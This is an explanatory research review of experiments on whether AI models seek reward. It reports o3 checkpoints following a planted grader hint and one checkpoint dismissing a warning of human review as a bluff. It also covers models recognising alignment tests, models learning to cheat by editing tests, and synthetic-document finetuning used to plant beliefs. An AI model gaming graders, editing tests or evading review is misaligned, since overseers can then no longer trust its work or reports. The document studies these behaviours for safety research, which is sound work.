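They compared three versions of the model: an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through that training), a late checkpoint, and the o3 that OpenAI released, which had also received safety training. The late checkpoint consistently had a higher gaming rate than the other two.

Højmark and colleagues give an example from a late checkpoint. The user asked for a random odd number, but a stray-looking block of metadata contained a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

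This is closest to the version of Hubinger's protocol in which the agent sees the reward for each action in advance. The model can act on the information immediately, without searching. But here the researchers did not first train the model with the reward field visible, so it has to understand the field from what it knows about words like "reward".

### Reward, a conspicuous hint or a misunderstanding

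An odd answer has at least three possible explanations. The model may be seeking reward. It may be reacting to a conspicuous hint, which the researchers compared to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown in the first act has to go off later. Or it may have misunderstood the task and think the people giving it really want an odd number. The researchers varied the prompt in several ways that provide some evidence about which explanation is right.

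| Change to the prompt | Late checkpoint | Reward-seeking | Conspicuous hint | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the field "score" or "grade" | Follows the hint | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Call it "cost" or "loss" | Does not follow it | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Reword the instructions | Rate varies, but stays above the other two versions | Fits in part | Fits | Fits |
| Put the hint in code | Decodes and follows it | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
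| State that following the hint is unwanted | Still follows it sometimes | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |

The change of name is the most useful control, because the hint is equally conspicuous whether odd numbers earn a reward or incur a cost. A simple model shows what it can and cannot exclude. Let the log-odds of an odd answer be

ln [P(odd) / P(even)] = s + b·r + c·w.

Here s is how much seeing odd numbers mentioned shifts the model toward choosing one. The variable r is +1 if the field attaches a reward to odd numbers and −1 if it attaches a penalty, and w is +1 if the model predicts people want an odd number and −1 if it predicts they want an even one. The weights b and c are how much r and w affect the model's choice.

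If the model understands the user's request, w is −1 throughout. The log-odds are then s + b − c with a reward and s − b − c with a cost, a difference of 2b. A model that only reacts to conspicuous hints has b = 0 and should answer the same way in both cases. The late checkpoint answered differently, so salience cannot fully explain its behavior.

This control does not rule out misunderstanding. A model with b = 0 might take a reward for odd numbers as a sign that people want odd numbers, and a cost as a sign that they don't. Then w changes with the name of the field, and the log-odds differ by 2c even though the model does not seek reward.

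None of the explanations accounts well for "evaluation", which the researchers list with "cost" and "loss" as names that stopped the model from following the hint. An evaluation is not something to minimise, and a model trying to please a grader might be expected to care about it. Perhaps the word does not make clear whether odd numbers would get a good or bad evaluation.

The encoded hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language that uses only a few punctuation marks and is hard to read. The late checkpoint decoded the hint entirely in its written reasoning and then followed it. A model that was merely echoing the word "odd" would not have decoded the hint. But a block of strange code is conspicuous, and a model with a lot of practice at puzzles may treat it as a puzzle meant to be solved.

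In case the model had misunderstood what they wanted, the researchers told it that this was a test of reward hacking, then that following the hint would be misaligned, and then that they did not want this behaviour. The late checkpoint still sometimes answered with an odd number. In the formula, these statements should hold w at −1, so any remaining odd answers would come from s or b.

The explicit statements may not always have fixed the model's belief about what people want. In the discussion of the post, one of the people who had studied the model said that it often talked itself into misbehaving by reasoning that its developers wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. Such a model could understand the statement and still believe that people want the odd number. The best way to isolate b would be to keep the explicit statement and change only "reward" to "cost". If odd answers then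 become rarer, neither the conspicuous hint nor a fixed belief about what people want can explain the difference.

Models other than o3 also persist in this behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a range of models in environments with exploitable flaws, and explicitly telling them not to exploit particular features of the environment did not fully stop them. In four pairs of open models, the versions trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited flaws 32% to 170% more often than those without it. However, these rates include every kind of exploit, and as the opening section explained, a model can learn to exploit flaws without seeking reward.

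### Did interest in reward grow during training?

The late checkpoint's higher gaming rate could mean that b rose during training or that c fell. Højmark and colleagues found that the late checkpoint scored lower than the early one on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following that is unrelated to graders. A model that gives less weight to the user's request will give more odd numbers even if it gives the reward no more weight than before. With s = 0 and b = 1, for example, reducing c from 3 to 2 raises the gaming rate from 12% to 27%.

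Weaker obedience could explain part of the increase, but it doesn't explain the results alone, because a model that ignored the user would also give odd numbers when they carried a cost. Comparing the reward and cost versions at each checkpoint would help, since their log-odds differ by 2b however obedient the model is, provided it understands the request. This may take many samples, because the cost version may produce very few odd answers.

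Other prompts that state a reward do not show a consistent increase in reward-seeking from early to late checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues ran five tests of this kind, including an odd-or-even task, on an early and a late checkpoint. The early checkpoint was more inclined towards reward in two tests, the late one in two, and they tied in the fifth. Across their tests for reward-seeking, both checkpoints wrote about the grader in about 30% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in about 40%. The results may be inconsistent partly because a model can recognise a stated reward as a test and respond to being tested rather than to the reward.

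One of these tests uses Hubinger's idea of making the agent work for the information. The model had a programming task, and the file that would grade its work was hidden in its workspace. In tests where the model could run commands, it searched for material like this in roughly a quarter to a third of samples, and the late checkpoint did so more often than the early one. In one hand-picked case, a model found that the hidden grader checked for a particular way of processing text, and added that processing to a program that didn't need it. Searching for the grader is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than acting on its contents, because a careful programmer might also look around the workspace before starting.

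### Threats of being caught

Another version of the odd-or-even task added a line stating that some percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions, to make following the hint look like a poor choice. The late checkpoint's answers changed somewhat with the percentage, but it sometimes gave an odd number even when a check was almost certain.

This is awkward for a simple account of reward-seeking. Suppose the model takes the line to mean that a checked response earns 1 if it obeys the user and 0 if it doesn't, while the hint determines the reward of an unchecked one. If the probability of a check is p, then

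expected reward of an odd answer = 1 − p,
expected reward of an even answer = p.

A reward-seeker that believed the threat should switch to even numbers once p is above one half. The late checkpoint did not reliably switch, so either it was not choosing by expected reward or it did not believe the threat.

The model's written reasoning sometimes suggested that it didn't believe the prompt. In another version, the researchers told it that a person would read its reasoning whenever it disobeyed the user. It reasoned that nobody would look at it in such a huge dataset, and that the warning was meant to scare it. So it accepted the line about reward but dismissed the line about review. A model with a realistic picture of training might do this, because automatic graders score nearly everything and people read very little. But if an observer can decide afterwards which lines the model believed,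 almost any answer is consistent with reward-seeking. The researchers warn that these prompts measure which interpretation the model leans towards, and that we shouldn't assume it acts as if every line were true.

None of their variations quite matches the disconnected light. Telling the model that nobody *wants* an odd number leaves open whether an odd number will be *rewarded*. The closest equivalent would be to tell it that the reward field is left over from another task and that the real grader rewards even numbers. A model that follows reward fields would still answer with an odd number, while a model that tracks the source of reward, and treats this information as true, would switch to an even one.

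### The lower rate in the released model

The released o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint, and *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* confirms in its discussion that safety training came between the two. That training may have reduced the model's interest in reward, or taught it when to hide that interest. Participants in the discussion disagreed about which was more likely. One thought the released model mostly avoided the hint for good reasons. Another was willing to bet that the model often avoided it because it had recognised an alignment test, which it wrote about explicitly and at length.

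OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) found a similar ambiguity in other tests of the same model. In a task that tempts the model to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between the late checkpoint and release, and the share of responses that reasoned about scoring or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In an impossible programming task, that share fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons in the falsification task or had just stopped writing down its other reasons.

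In the odd-or-even task, researchers could remove the remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, let it continue from there many times, and see whether odd answers become more common. The team had not tried this at the time of the discussion.

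## Giving reward feedback during a test episode

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had no way to detect that reaching the end of the level no longer earned reward. An experimenter can provide this information by showing an agent the reward for each action while keeping its weights fixed. In this design, the experimenter displays the true reward and changes the environment so that following the correlate brings no reward or a penalty, whereas Hubinger's side-channel proposal would falsify the displayed reward.

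A reward-seeker should abandon the correlate after some bad feedback, while a correlate-follower should keep following it. The comparison is fair only if the agent has the memory and time to use the feedback, and a more rewarding option than following the correlate.

### An agent that learned from a partner

The best-known experiment of this kind used an agent built for another purpose. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) set out to build an agent that could learn a route by watching someone else. Their agent moves around a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and several coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a cyclic order, in either direction, and the order changes from episode to episode. The first sphere it enters always gives +1. After that, the next sphere in the order gives +1 and a wrong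 sphere gives −1.

Nothing in the landscape shows the correct order. Five spheres can form 24 directed cycles, two of which are correct (one cycle and its reverse), so a random guess succeeds one time in twelve. The agent can find the order by trial and error or by following a partner, a bot scripted with the correct order. During training, the partner disappeared and reappeared at random within an episode, so the agent also had to remember the route.

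The agent received no reward for following the partner, though its training included an extra task, predicting where the partner was. Its network had a memory and received the agent's past reward as an input, so in principle the agent had the information to notice that a route was yielding no reward.

### The anti-expert

Shah and colleagues paired this agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They used worlds of 32 by 32 metres with obstacles and five spheres, ran 100 random seeds for each type of partner, and kept the partner present for the whole episode. The agent followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere, accumulating penalties.

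It scored far worse than a random policy. Acting randomly or doing nothing would usually earn 0 or 1. The scoring rules show how quickly a faithful follower falls below that. It gains a point at the first sphere and loses one at every sphere after it, so after n spheres its score is

1 − (n − 1) = 2 − n,

which is −10 after twelve spheres.

The agent still found its way around the obstacles, so it had not simply broken down. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues flipped its observations vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, a blog post about the work by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), described the agent as competently pursuing the goal of following its partner, even though it could observe the negative reward.

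### How much bad feedback should be enough?

Even a very trusting reward-seeker should not need many penalties. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance that its partner is an anti-expert. Suppose it also expects a good partner to lead it to a wrong sphere 1% of the time. Each penalty is then 100 times as likely with an anti-expert as with a good partner, so after k penalties the odds that the partner is an anti-expert are about

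10⁻⁶ · 100ᵏ.

After three penalties the odds are even, and after four they are 100 to 1.

Searching for the right order would also lose the agent fairly few points. The five spheres form ten pairs, and five of those pairs are neighbours in the right cycle. An agent that never repeats a pair that lost it a point, and never turns straight back after a correct move, can make at most five mistakes in the whole episode. If it can't search, it can stand still without losing any points.

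### Trust, inability or following

An agent that follows partners for their own sake would produce this result, but so might a reward-seeker that had never met a bad partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues consider the behaviour unsurprising because their agent had encountered only near-perfect experts in training. In the calculation above, this corresponds to a starting probability of zero, which penalties cannot raise. The agent may even have learned to respond to penalties by following more closely, because a penalty in training presumably meant that it had strayed from the partner's route.

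Alternatively, the agent may have been reward-seeking but unable to explore while a partner was present. Bhoopchand and colleagues had already tested their agent in four situations that help assess these explanations. They illustrate each situation with a single episode.

| What the partner did | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Stayed away throughout | Failed to solve the task |
| Showed the right route for 900 steps, then a wrong one | Followed it onto the wrong route |
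| Showed the right route for half the episode, then left | Kept repeating the right route |
| Showed a wrong route for half the episode, then left | Kept repeating the wrong route |

The agent kept repeating a wrong route after the partner had left, and it also failed when there had never been a partner, so the partner's presence was not the only thing preventing exploration. The agent seems to have been unable to search for the right order in such worlds at all. Its failure to find that order with the anti-expert is therefore weak evidence about what it was pursuing.

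The episode in which the partner changed routes is more informative because the agent didn't have to search for a rewarded route. It had just spent 900 steps on one, and it could repeat such a route from memory when a partner vanished. Yet when the partner switched to a wrong route, the agent followed it and received penalties. A reward-seeker that used its feedback should have returned to the old route. The agent may have forgotten that route while following the new one, but if it hadn't, partner-following explains the episode much better than reward-seeking does.

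Calling the agent a reward-seeker that trusts its partner completely, whatever rewards it receives, would add nothing to saying that it follows its partner.

One of the network's memory cells also responded whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether that sphere had given a reward or a penalty. This is consistent with the agent tracking its route and not its score, although other cells may have encoded the reward.

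### The same design can learn to search

A simpler training run by Bhoopchand and colleagues shows that a network of this design can use its reward input. They trained it on an easy version of the task, with four spheres on flat ground and no obstacles. To measure how much the agent relied on its partner, they calculated

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo) / E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo) / E,

where E is the partner's score and the A terms are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half. CT is near 0 for an agent that does not use its partner, about 0.75 for one that only follows, and close to 1 for one that follows and then remembers.

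In the easy task, CT rose to 0.75 and then towards 1 as the agent learned to follow its partner and remember the order. CT then fell towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to work out the order alone by trying spheres and sticking with those that gave reward. Only the partner and the reward revealed the order, so an agent that could find it without the partner must have been using the reward.

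The agent that Shah and colleagues tested had instead trained on tasks that became harder as it improved, with larger worlds, rougher ground and more obstacles. This kept CT high, and the agent never became independent. It may therefore have ignored penalties because of this training schedule, under which following the partner remained more useful than experimenting.

This also makes it debatable whether the anti-expert case meets Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which excludes failures of capability. They list the agent's capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent, and neither is enough to find the right order when the only partner follows a wrong one. Their tuning test, which here would mean briefly training the agent further alongside anti-experts, could settle the question.

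Several other controls are missing:

- **Hide or falsify the reward input.** If the agent takes the same path behind the anti-expert when its display shows +1 at every sphere, it is not using the display there.
- **Test the agent that can search.** The agent from the easy task can find the order alone. If it follows an anti-expert anyway, inability is no excuse.
- **Offer two partners, one right and one wrong.** A reward-seeker could switch partners without searching.
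- **Show the right route, then a wrong one, then remove the partner.** If the agent goes back to the right route, it had remembered it all along.

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with partners of varying quality as a remedy. Such training would also make it useful for the agent to track its reward, so if it still failed to respond to the anti-expert, that would be stronger evidence against reward-seeking.

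### Agents trained to learn within an episode

Bhoopchand and colleagues describe their method as a form of meta-learning, in which training produces a network that can itself learn new tasks. When both the training and the network's own learning use reward, researchers call it meta-reinforcement learning. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) describes it as two loops. The outer loop changes the network's weights over many tasks. In the inner loop, the weights are fixed and the network adapts to one task through its memory.

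An agent of this kind chooses each action from everything it has seen so far, including its rewards:

a_t ~ π( · | o₁, a₁, r₁, …, o_t ; θ),

where o is an observation, a an action and r a reward. The outer loop looks for weights θ that give a high total reward on average over tasks.

An agent needs the reward input when nothing else reveals which task it is in, as with the two levers in the opening section. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, the other gives nothing, and a coin toss at the start of each episode decides which is which. Without seeing its reward, no agent can average more than 5 points over ten pulls. An agent that sees its reward can average 9.5 by switching levers if the first pull gives nothing and staying if it gives 1.

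The sphere task would have the same structure without a partner. With a reliable partner, the agent can learn the order by watching it and needs its reward input much less. This may be why an agent that had everything it needed to learn from reward ignored it.

Even an agent that adapts to reward may not value it. The lever agent only needs to repeat its last pull if the number was 1 and switch otherwise. The number may matter to it only as a sign of which lever to pull, just as the partner was a sign of which sphere to visit.

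Fang and Rajan's experiment illustrates this, because they trained their network without using reward. They gave a small transformer a record of another agent's exploration of a 5-by-5 grid, including where it had found a hidden reward. They then used the correct answers to train the transformer to predict the best move from a given square. In new grids with unfamiliar observations, it performed almost as well as possible once a single reward had appeared in the record. It also took shortcuts that were not in the record in more than 60% of test runs, compared with 2% for a policy that moved at random.

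Training taught this network only to give the right answer, and the reward in its record was a clue to that answer. Its behavior still looks like fast, flexible reward-seeking, and it meets the looser definition in this reference because moving the reward in its record changes where it goes. A further test could include a square with a reward of 3, when training had contained only 0s and 1s. An agent that seeks more reward should prefer that square, while one that has learned that a 1 marks the destination has no particular reason to.

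An agent that adapts to feedback is therefore not just going to the same place or following the same partner whatever happens. However, adaptation does not show whether the agent values reward or only uses it to identify what to do.

### Language models that see their scores

Experimenters can test a language model in a similar way without special training. They give it a task, score its answer, and put the answer and the score into the next prompt. The weights stay fixed, so any improvement has to come from the prompt. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, though they disagree about whether it is really reinforcement learning.

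Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that it does. They showed the model all of its earlier attempts with a number labelled "Reward", and asked it either to try something different or to use the earlier attempts to get a higher reward. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and, in response to a separate prompt, scored each step.

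After 50 attempts, the model had solved 90% of 100 puzzles. Sampling independent attempts and having a perfect checker pick the best one solved only 49%. Two methods in which the model wrote itself verbal feedback reached 47% and 44%.

To test whether the scores mattered, Song and colleagues set every reward to zero in one version. In another, they removed the rewards and only asked the model for something different each time. Performance dropped. They also randomly labelled the earlier attempts of a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, with 1 or 10 and examined its attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier text to draw on. In 597 of the 2,048 heads, attention to an attempt varied detectably with its label, compared with about 102 expected by chance. However, with 500 observations per head, even a correlation of about 0.09 is detectable, so many of these effects may be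 very small.

Another of their tests asked the model to reproduce the abstracts of 30 papers published after its training data ended. The model saw only each paper's title, and its reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that it reproduced. The reward reached 0.59 over 200 rounds, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. Apart from the title, the reward was the model's only information about the hidden text, so this is good evidence that it can learn from a numerical reward. But some of the gain could have come from writing longer abstracts, since this measure does not penalise extra words. A version with random rewards would help rule that out.

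### Flipped, random and missing rewards

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) put the idea to a harder test. They used two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward was the share of tests a program passed. They also used ScienceWorld, a text-based game about simple science experiments. The model's attempts accumulated in the prompt with true rewards, flipped rewards that made the best attempts look worst, random rewards or no rewards.

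The model, Qwen-3.5-9B, improved in all four cases. With flipped rewards, it did slightly worse on the programming problems than with true ones, but still clearly better than a model with no record of earlier attempts. Random rewards worked about as well as true ones. On MBPP+, the final score was 0.028 higher with true rewards than with random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval −0.042 to 0.098). On HumanEval+, the difference was 0.005.

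The attempts themselves seem to have influenced the model more than their scores did. Kwon and colleagues measured how much the per-token log-probability of an earlier program rose when that program was in the prompt. For the lowest-scoring program, it rose by 0.416 with no rewards shown. Adding or changing rewards shifted this kind of effect by at most 0.058, about 14% as much. Telling the model that all its attempts had failed, or asking it to try a different direction, did little to stop it from repeating them.

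The reward pushed the model in the expected direction. The model reproduced the best program in 3.0% of its answers when the label was true and in 1.6% when the label was flipped. The absolute difference is small, but flipping one label roughly halved the rate. Moving the same program to the end of the list had a larger effect, raising the rate to 13.2%.

Kwon and colleagues also gave six models a fixed set of five attempts per problem and changed only the rewards. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better than it did without seeing any attempts. In 133, the model improved, but true rewards did no better than random or flipped ones. True rewards beat both in only 14 combinations.

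The figure of 14 probably understates the influence of reward. If rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would still come out on top by luck in about a third of the 147 cases with an improvement. They did so in only about a tenth, so many cases were presumably ties, which the researchers counted as showing no sensitivity to reward. But when a problem is so easy that the model solves it under every label, the tie doesn't show whether the model reads the labels.

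In ScienceWorld, flipping the reward labels hurt performance more when Kwon and colleagues used words ranging from "failure" to "success" instead of numbers. If flipping numerical rewards doesn't change a model's behavior, the model may therefore be poor at using numbers rather than insensitive to how well it did.

### Do the two studies conflict?

In both studies, language models responded to the reward, but the results differ on how much of the improvement depends on it. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

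Song and colleagues' zero rewards differ from random or missing rewards. A row of zeros indicates that everything the model tried was worthless, which could lead it to abandon a promising approach. Random rewards mislead it about only some attempts, and without rewards, the model can judge its attempts for itself.

The studies also measured success differently. Song and colleagues' main comparison of these versions tracks the best result so far, while Kwon and colleagues averaged the score at each round. Tracking the best result can magnify a small advantage. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

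1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰.

This is 64% for p = 0.02 and 92% for p = 0.05. A difference of 0.03 per attempt would be well within Kwon and colleagues' margin of error on MBPP+, but here it changes the final result by 28 percentage points.

The two studies also used different models and feedback. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a score for each step of a puzzle, which shows where a solution went wrong. Kwon and colleagues gave their models one score for a whole program and did not test any very large models. Both studies used ScienceWorld, but Song and colleagues showed the reward after every action, while Kwon and colleagues gave the total for each episode.

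The results are therefore compatible, but the two groups disagree about how to interpret them. Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning emerges while the model is running. Kwon and colleagues think the model mostly imitates the examples in its prompt, whatever their scores. Researchers could test which account better describes a given model by running all the reward edits on that model with the same tasks and reporting both the average and the best result.

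Neither study fully isolates reward-seeking. Zeroing the rewards also hurts the performance of a model whose only goal is to solve the puzzle, because it loses useful information about its earlier attempts. Song and colleagues often asked for higher rewards in their prompts, so a model that was only following instructions would also pursue reward.

Flipping the rewards is a better test when the model can judge its own attempts. A model that pursues the displayed reward should copy the worst programs, because they now have the highest rewards, while a model that aims to write working code should copy the best. The models Kwon and colleagues tested followed the displayed rewards only to a limited extent. This is evidence against a strong tendency to pursue displayed reward in these tasks. It isn't evidence that the models aimed to write working code, since scrambled programs in the prompt helped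 them about as much as intact ones.

### A small effect can mislead

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) tests whether finding little change after removing the reward from a network's input shows that reward played little part in the behaviour. The test used simulated choosers whose rules were known. In one task, each chooser picked among four levers whose payouts drifted over time. Xie trained networks to predict the choices, then replaced the rewards in their input with another chooser's and left the past choices unchanged.

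The swap should have had a large effect on choosers guided entirely by reward. When applied to the true rule, it raised the average surprise at the actual choices by 2.067 nats, dividing the probability of those choices by about 8. The increase was much smaller for the trained networks, at 0.458 nats for a GRU (a small network with memory), 0.194 for a fine-tuned LLaMA language model and 0.084 for a small transformer.

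The networks could predict choices without accurate rewards because past choices contained much of the same information. If a chooser keeps pulling one lever, that lever has probably been giving rewards. A LLaMA model trained without rewards gave the actual choices a typical probability of about 62%, compared with 68% for one trained with rewards and 25% for guessing.

Xie's networks predicted someone else's choices and received no reward themselves, so this result does not contradict Kwon and colleagues, who edited the input of the models they wanted to understand. But it does count against inferring that an agent cares little about reward from a predictor's small response to a change in its reward input. For example, hiding the reward from a network trained to imitate the sphere agent would not show whether the sphere agent itself used its reward.

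The way of editing the reward matters too. On a separate set of choosers guided entirely by reward, Xie compared swapping the rewards with deleting them, and measured the increase in surprise in nats:

| Network | Rewards swapped | Rewards deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.502 | 0.470 |
| Transformer | 0.094 | 0.220 |
| LLaMA | 0.206 | 0.152 |

Deletion affected the transformer more than swapping did, but swapping had the larger effect on the other two. Even the true rule's results differed, from 2.060 nats when Xie swapped the rewards to 1.043 nats when every reward became 50.

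Deleting the rewards also worsened the transformer's predictions by 0.257 nats for choosers that ignored reward, probably because deletion shifts the position of everything else in the input. An experimenter who wants to hide reward from an agent should therefore try the same edit on an agent known to ignore reward, to measure how much the edit itself disrupts behavior.

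## Changing what the agent believes its grader rewards

In the odd-or-even task, the late o3 checkpoint accepted a statement about reward but dismissed a warning about human review as a bluff. If a model chooses which parts of its prompt to believe, an experimenter cannot reliably change its beliefs about reward through the prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore instilled the beliefs through further training and left them out of the prompt.

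### When the model recognises the test

Højmark and colleagues show three hand-picked responses to prompts in which a grader preferred one thing and another party preferred the opposite. One model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

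The model that sided with users is the hardest to interpret, because its choice would normally count against reward-seeking but it gave reward as its reason. Suppose a reward-seeker recognises the test nine times in ten, and only then sides with users, to please the real grader. A model that simply serves users sides with them every time. It is then only 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 times as likely as the reward-seeker to side with users, so the choice is almost no evidence either way.

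Test recognition can also distort comparisons between checkpoints. OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about the wider situation, including oversight and grading, over the course of its capabilities-focused training. A later checkpoint may therefore answer differently because it is better at recognizing tests, even if it seeks reward as strongly as before.

A model may also disbelieve the prompt. To isolate the grader's influence, the experimenter wants a grader preference that the model has no other reason to follow, and such preferences tend to sound made up. For example, few models would believe a prompt saying that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop.

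### Planting a belief

The method is called contrastive synthetic document finetuning. Finetuning is further training of an existing model, and the synthetic documents are texts that a language model has written as though some invented fact were true. The experimenter proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a feature of the model's work with two incompatible options. One of the three coding features was whether to build a list with a list comprehension, which is a compact Python expression, or with an explicit for-loop. The others were single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or code that stops when it meets one.
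2. Choose a rival to the grader. Højmark and colleagues used the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and a fictional EU law, which they expected to matter least to a model writing code.
3. Describe two imaginary worlds. In one, the grader rewards comprehensions and the rival wants for-loops. In the other, they want the reverse.
4. Have a language model turn each description into a list of facts, and then into blog posts, memos, news articles and academic papers. Each party's preference gets about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens.
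5. Finetune one copy of the model under study on the documents from each world.
6. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning anyone's preference, and count how often each copy uses comprehensions.

The documents describe what the grader and its rival want, but never show an AI system acting on it. If they did, the model could imitate that behaviour regardless of who wanted it. Højmark and colleagues also matched the two parties' documents in number, length and tone.

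Models in early trials often failed to use the planted facts, so the researchers left out the tag that usually starts each document and the ordinary text that is usually mixed into the training data. Both are meant to stop a model from bringing up planted facts where they are irrelevant. Earlier work had found that leaving them out makes it slightly easier for the model to recognise that a belief was planted. The researchers therefore searched about 80,000 responses for signs that the models thought someone had planted the information, and found no clear case. A model could still have suspected this without writing it down.

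In the discussion of Højmark and colleagues' forum post, one of the researchers expected that fake documents might stop working on more capable models, because those models would have a more coherent picture of the world and detect false information more easily. Developers could also train a model to detect planted facts, perhaps without intending to.

### The grader gap

Let f be a feature such as comprehensions and ¬f its opposite. G_f means that the grader prefers f in the documents, and D_¬f that the rival prefers the opposite. If R is the share of a copy's valid responses that have the feature, then

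grader gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

Suppose the copy whose grader rewards comprehensions writes them in 70% of its responses, and the copy whose grader rewards for-loops writes comprehensions in 30%. The gap is 40 percentage points, which means the grader has more influence than the rival. If the percentages were reversed, the gap would be −40 points and the rival would have more influence.

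Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%, so Højmark and colleagues also use a difference in log-odds:

Δ = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)],

where R₁ and R₂ are the two rates in the formula above. Rates of 70% and 30% give Δ ≈ 1.69. Rates of 99% and 95% give almost the same value, 1.65, although they differ by only 4 points. This lets the researchers average features that the model uses at very different rates. They smooth each rate slightly, as if they had seen one extra response of each kind, so that a rate of exactly 0% or 100% does not produce an infinite value.

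### Belief transfer and salience

The researchers first planted one party's preference at a time, using documents about that party. In models they had trained to please a known party, the behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents were about. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

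Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. It can be sensible, since someone who hears that a code grader rewards comprehensions may well infer that users like them too. Salience is another problem, because a model that has just read thousands of documents about comprehensions may write more of them for that reason alone.

A simple model similar to the one for the odd-or-even task shows what pairing the documents achieves. Let the log-odds of using the feature be

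ln [P(f) / P(¬f)] = s + g·G + d·D.

G is +1 if the model believes the grader prefers f and −1 if it believes the grader prefers the opposite. D is defined the same way for the rival. The weights g and d measure how strongly each party's preferences influence the model, and s covers the model's habits and any effect of salience.

When the documents cover only the grader, a model that assumes the rival agrees has D = G, and its two copies differ by 2(g + d), which can be large even if g is zero. With paired documents, D = −G and the copies differ by 2(g − d), which is positive only if the grader matters more than the rival. Salience cancels out if it affects both copies equally, which is plausible because each copy's documents describe both options.

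A grader can influence a model even when the gap is zero or below. With g = 1 and d = 2, for example, the grader influences the model, but the gap is still in the rival's favour.

Belief transfer could also involve a party that the documents leave out. When they set the grader against users, the model might infer that OpenAI's leadership agrees with OpenAI's grader, and follow the leadership. Let u and l be the weights of users and leadership, and t, between 0 and 1, the strength of the inference. A model that gives the grader no weight at all could then side with it against users if

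t·l > u,

and against the leadership if

t·u > l.

They can't both be true, since the first requires l > u and the second requires u > l. Testing the grader against each party in turn therefore gives stronger evidence than either test alone, at least if the model remembers both preferences in each pair.

### Models with known motives

Højmark and colleagues made the three models for their positive control from the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had it act for the grader, users or the leadership in tasks where these parties disagreed, and kept the attempts in which it did what the chosen party wanted. They then rewrote its reasoning in those attempts so that pleasing the party appeared to be its own goal, and finetuned the model on the result.

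On the short Python tasks, where the method identified the right party every time, the grader-pleasing model had an 81-point gap against users. But on three more complicated task sets, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader.

The researchers blame that model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training it to please users had worked least well. When asked directly whom it optimized for, the user-pleasing model named users 82% of the time, while the other two named the party they were trained to please at least 94% of the time. Training still moved the gap towards users on all four sets of tasks. This supports using the method to compare versions of a model, but a gap of zero may not mean that the grader and its rival matter equally to the model.

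The finetuning can also change the motive it is supposed to measure. Before finetuning, the three models did what their own party wanted in about 70% of held-out tasks. Afterwards, they did so in 37% to 46%, though each still favoured its own party over the others.

Two models from Redwood Research provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that gave reward for passing automatic tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. Averaged over the three rivals, the grader gap for comprehensions was:

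| Model | Original | After training that led to reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more and reasoned more openly about reward. The synthetic documents did not mention editing tests, so a habit of editing tests cannot directly explain why the models chose comprehensions. Something more general about how they respond to graders must have changed.

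Kimi's smaller gap is harder to interpret, because the documents were about OpenAI and Kimi comes from another company. In one set of tasks, Kimi almost never wrote code that catches errors, regardless of which grader preferences the documents described. It mentioned the planted preferences about such code in only about 1% of its responses to those tasks, so the researchers could learn little about its motives from this feature.

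### The rise during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets also involved a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitor, but for this measurement the researchers looked only at coding style.

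The average gap in the grader's favour grew from early to late checkpoints against all three rivals. For each rival, the estimated probability that the late gap was larger was 1.000. In pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, the average gap changed comparatively little, if at all.

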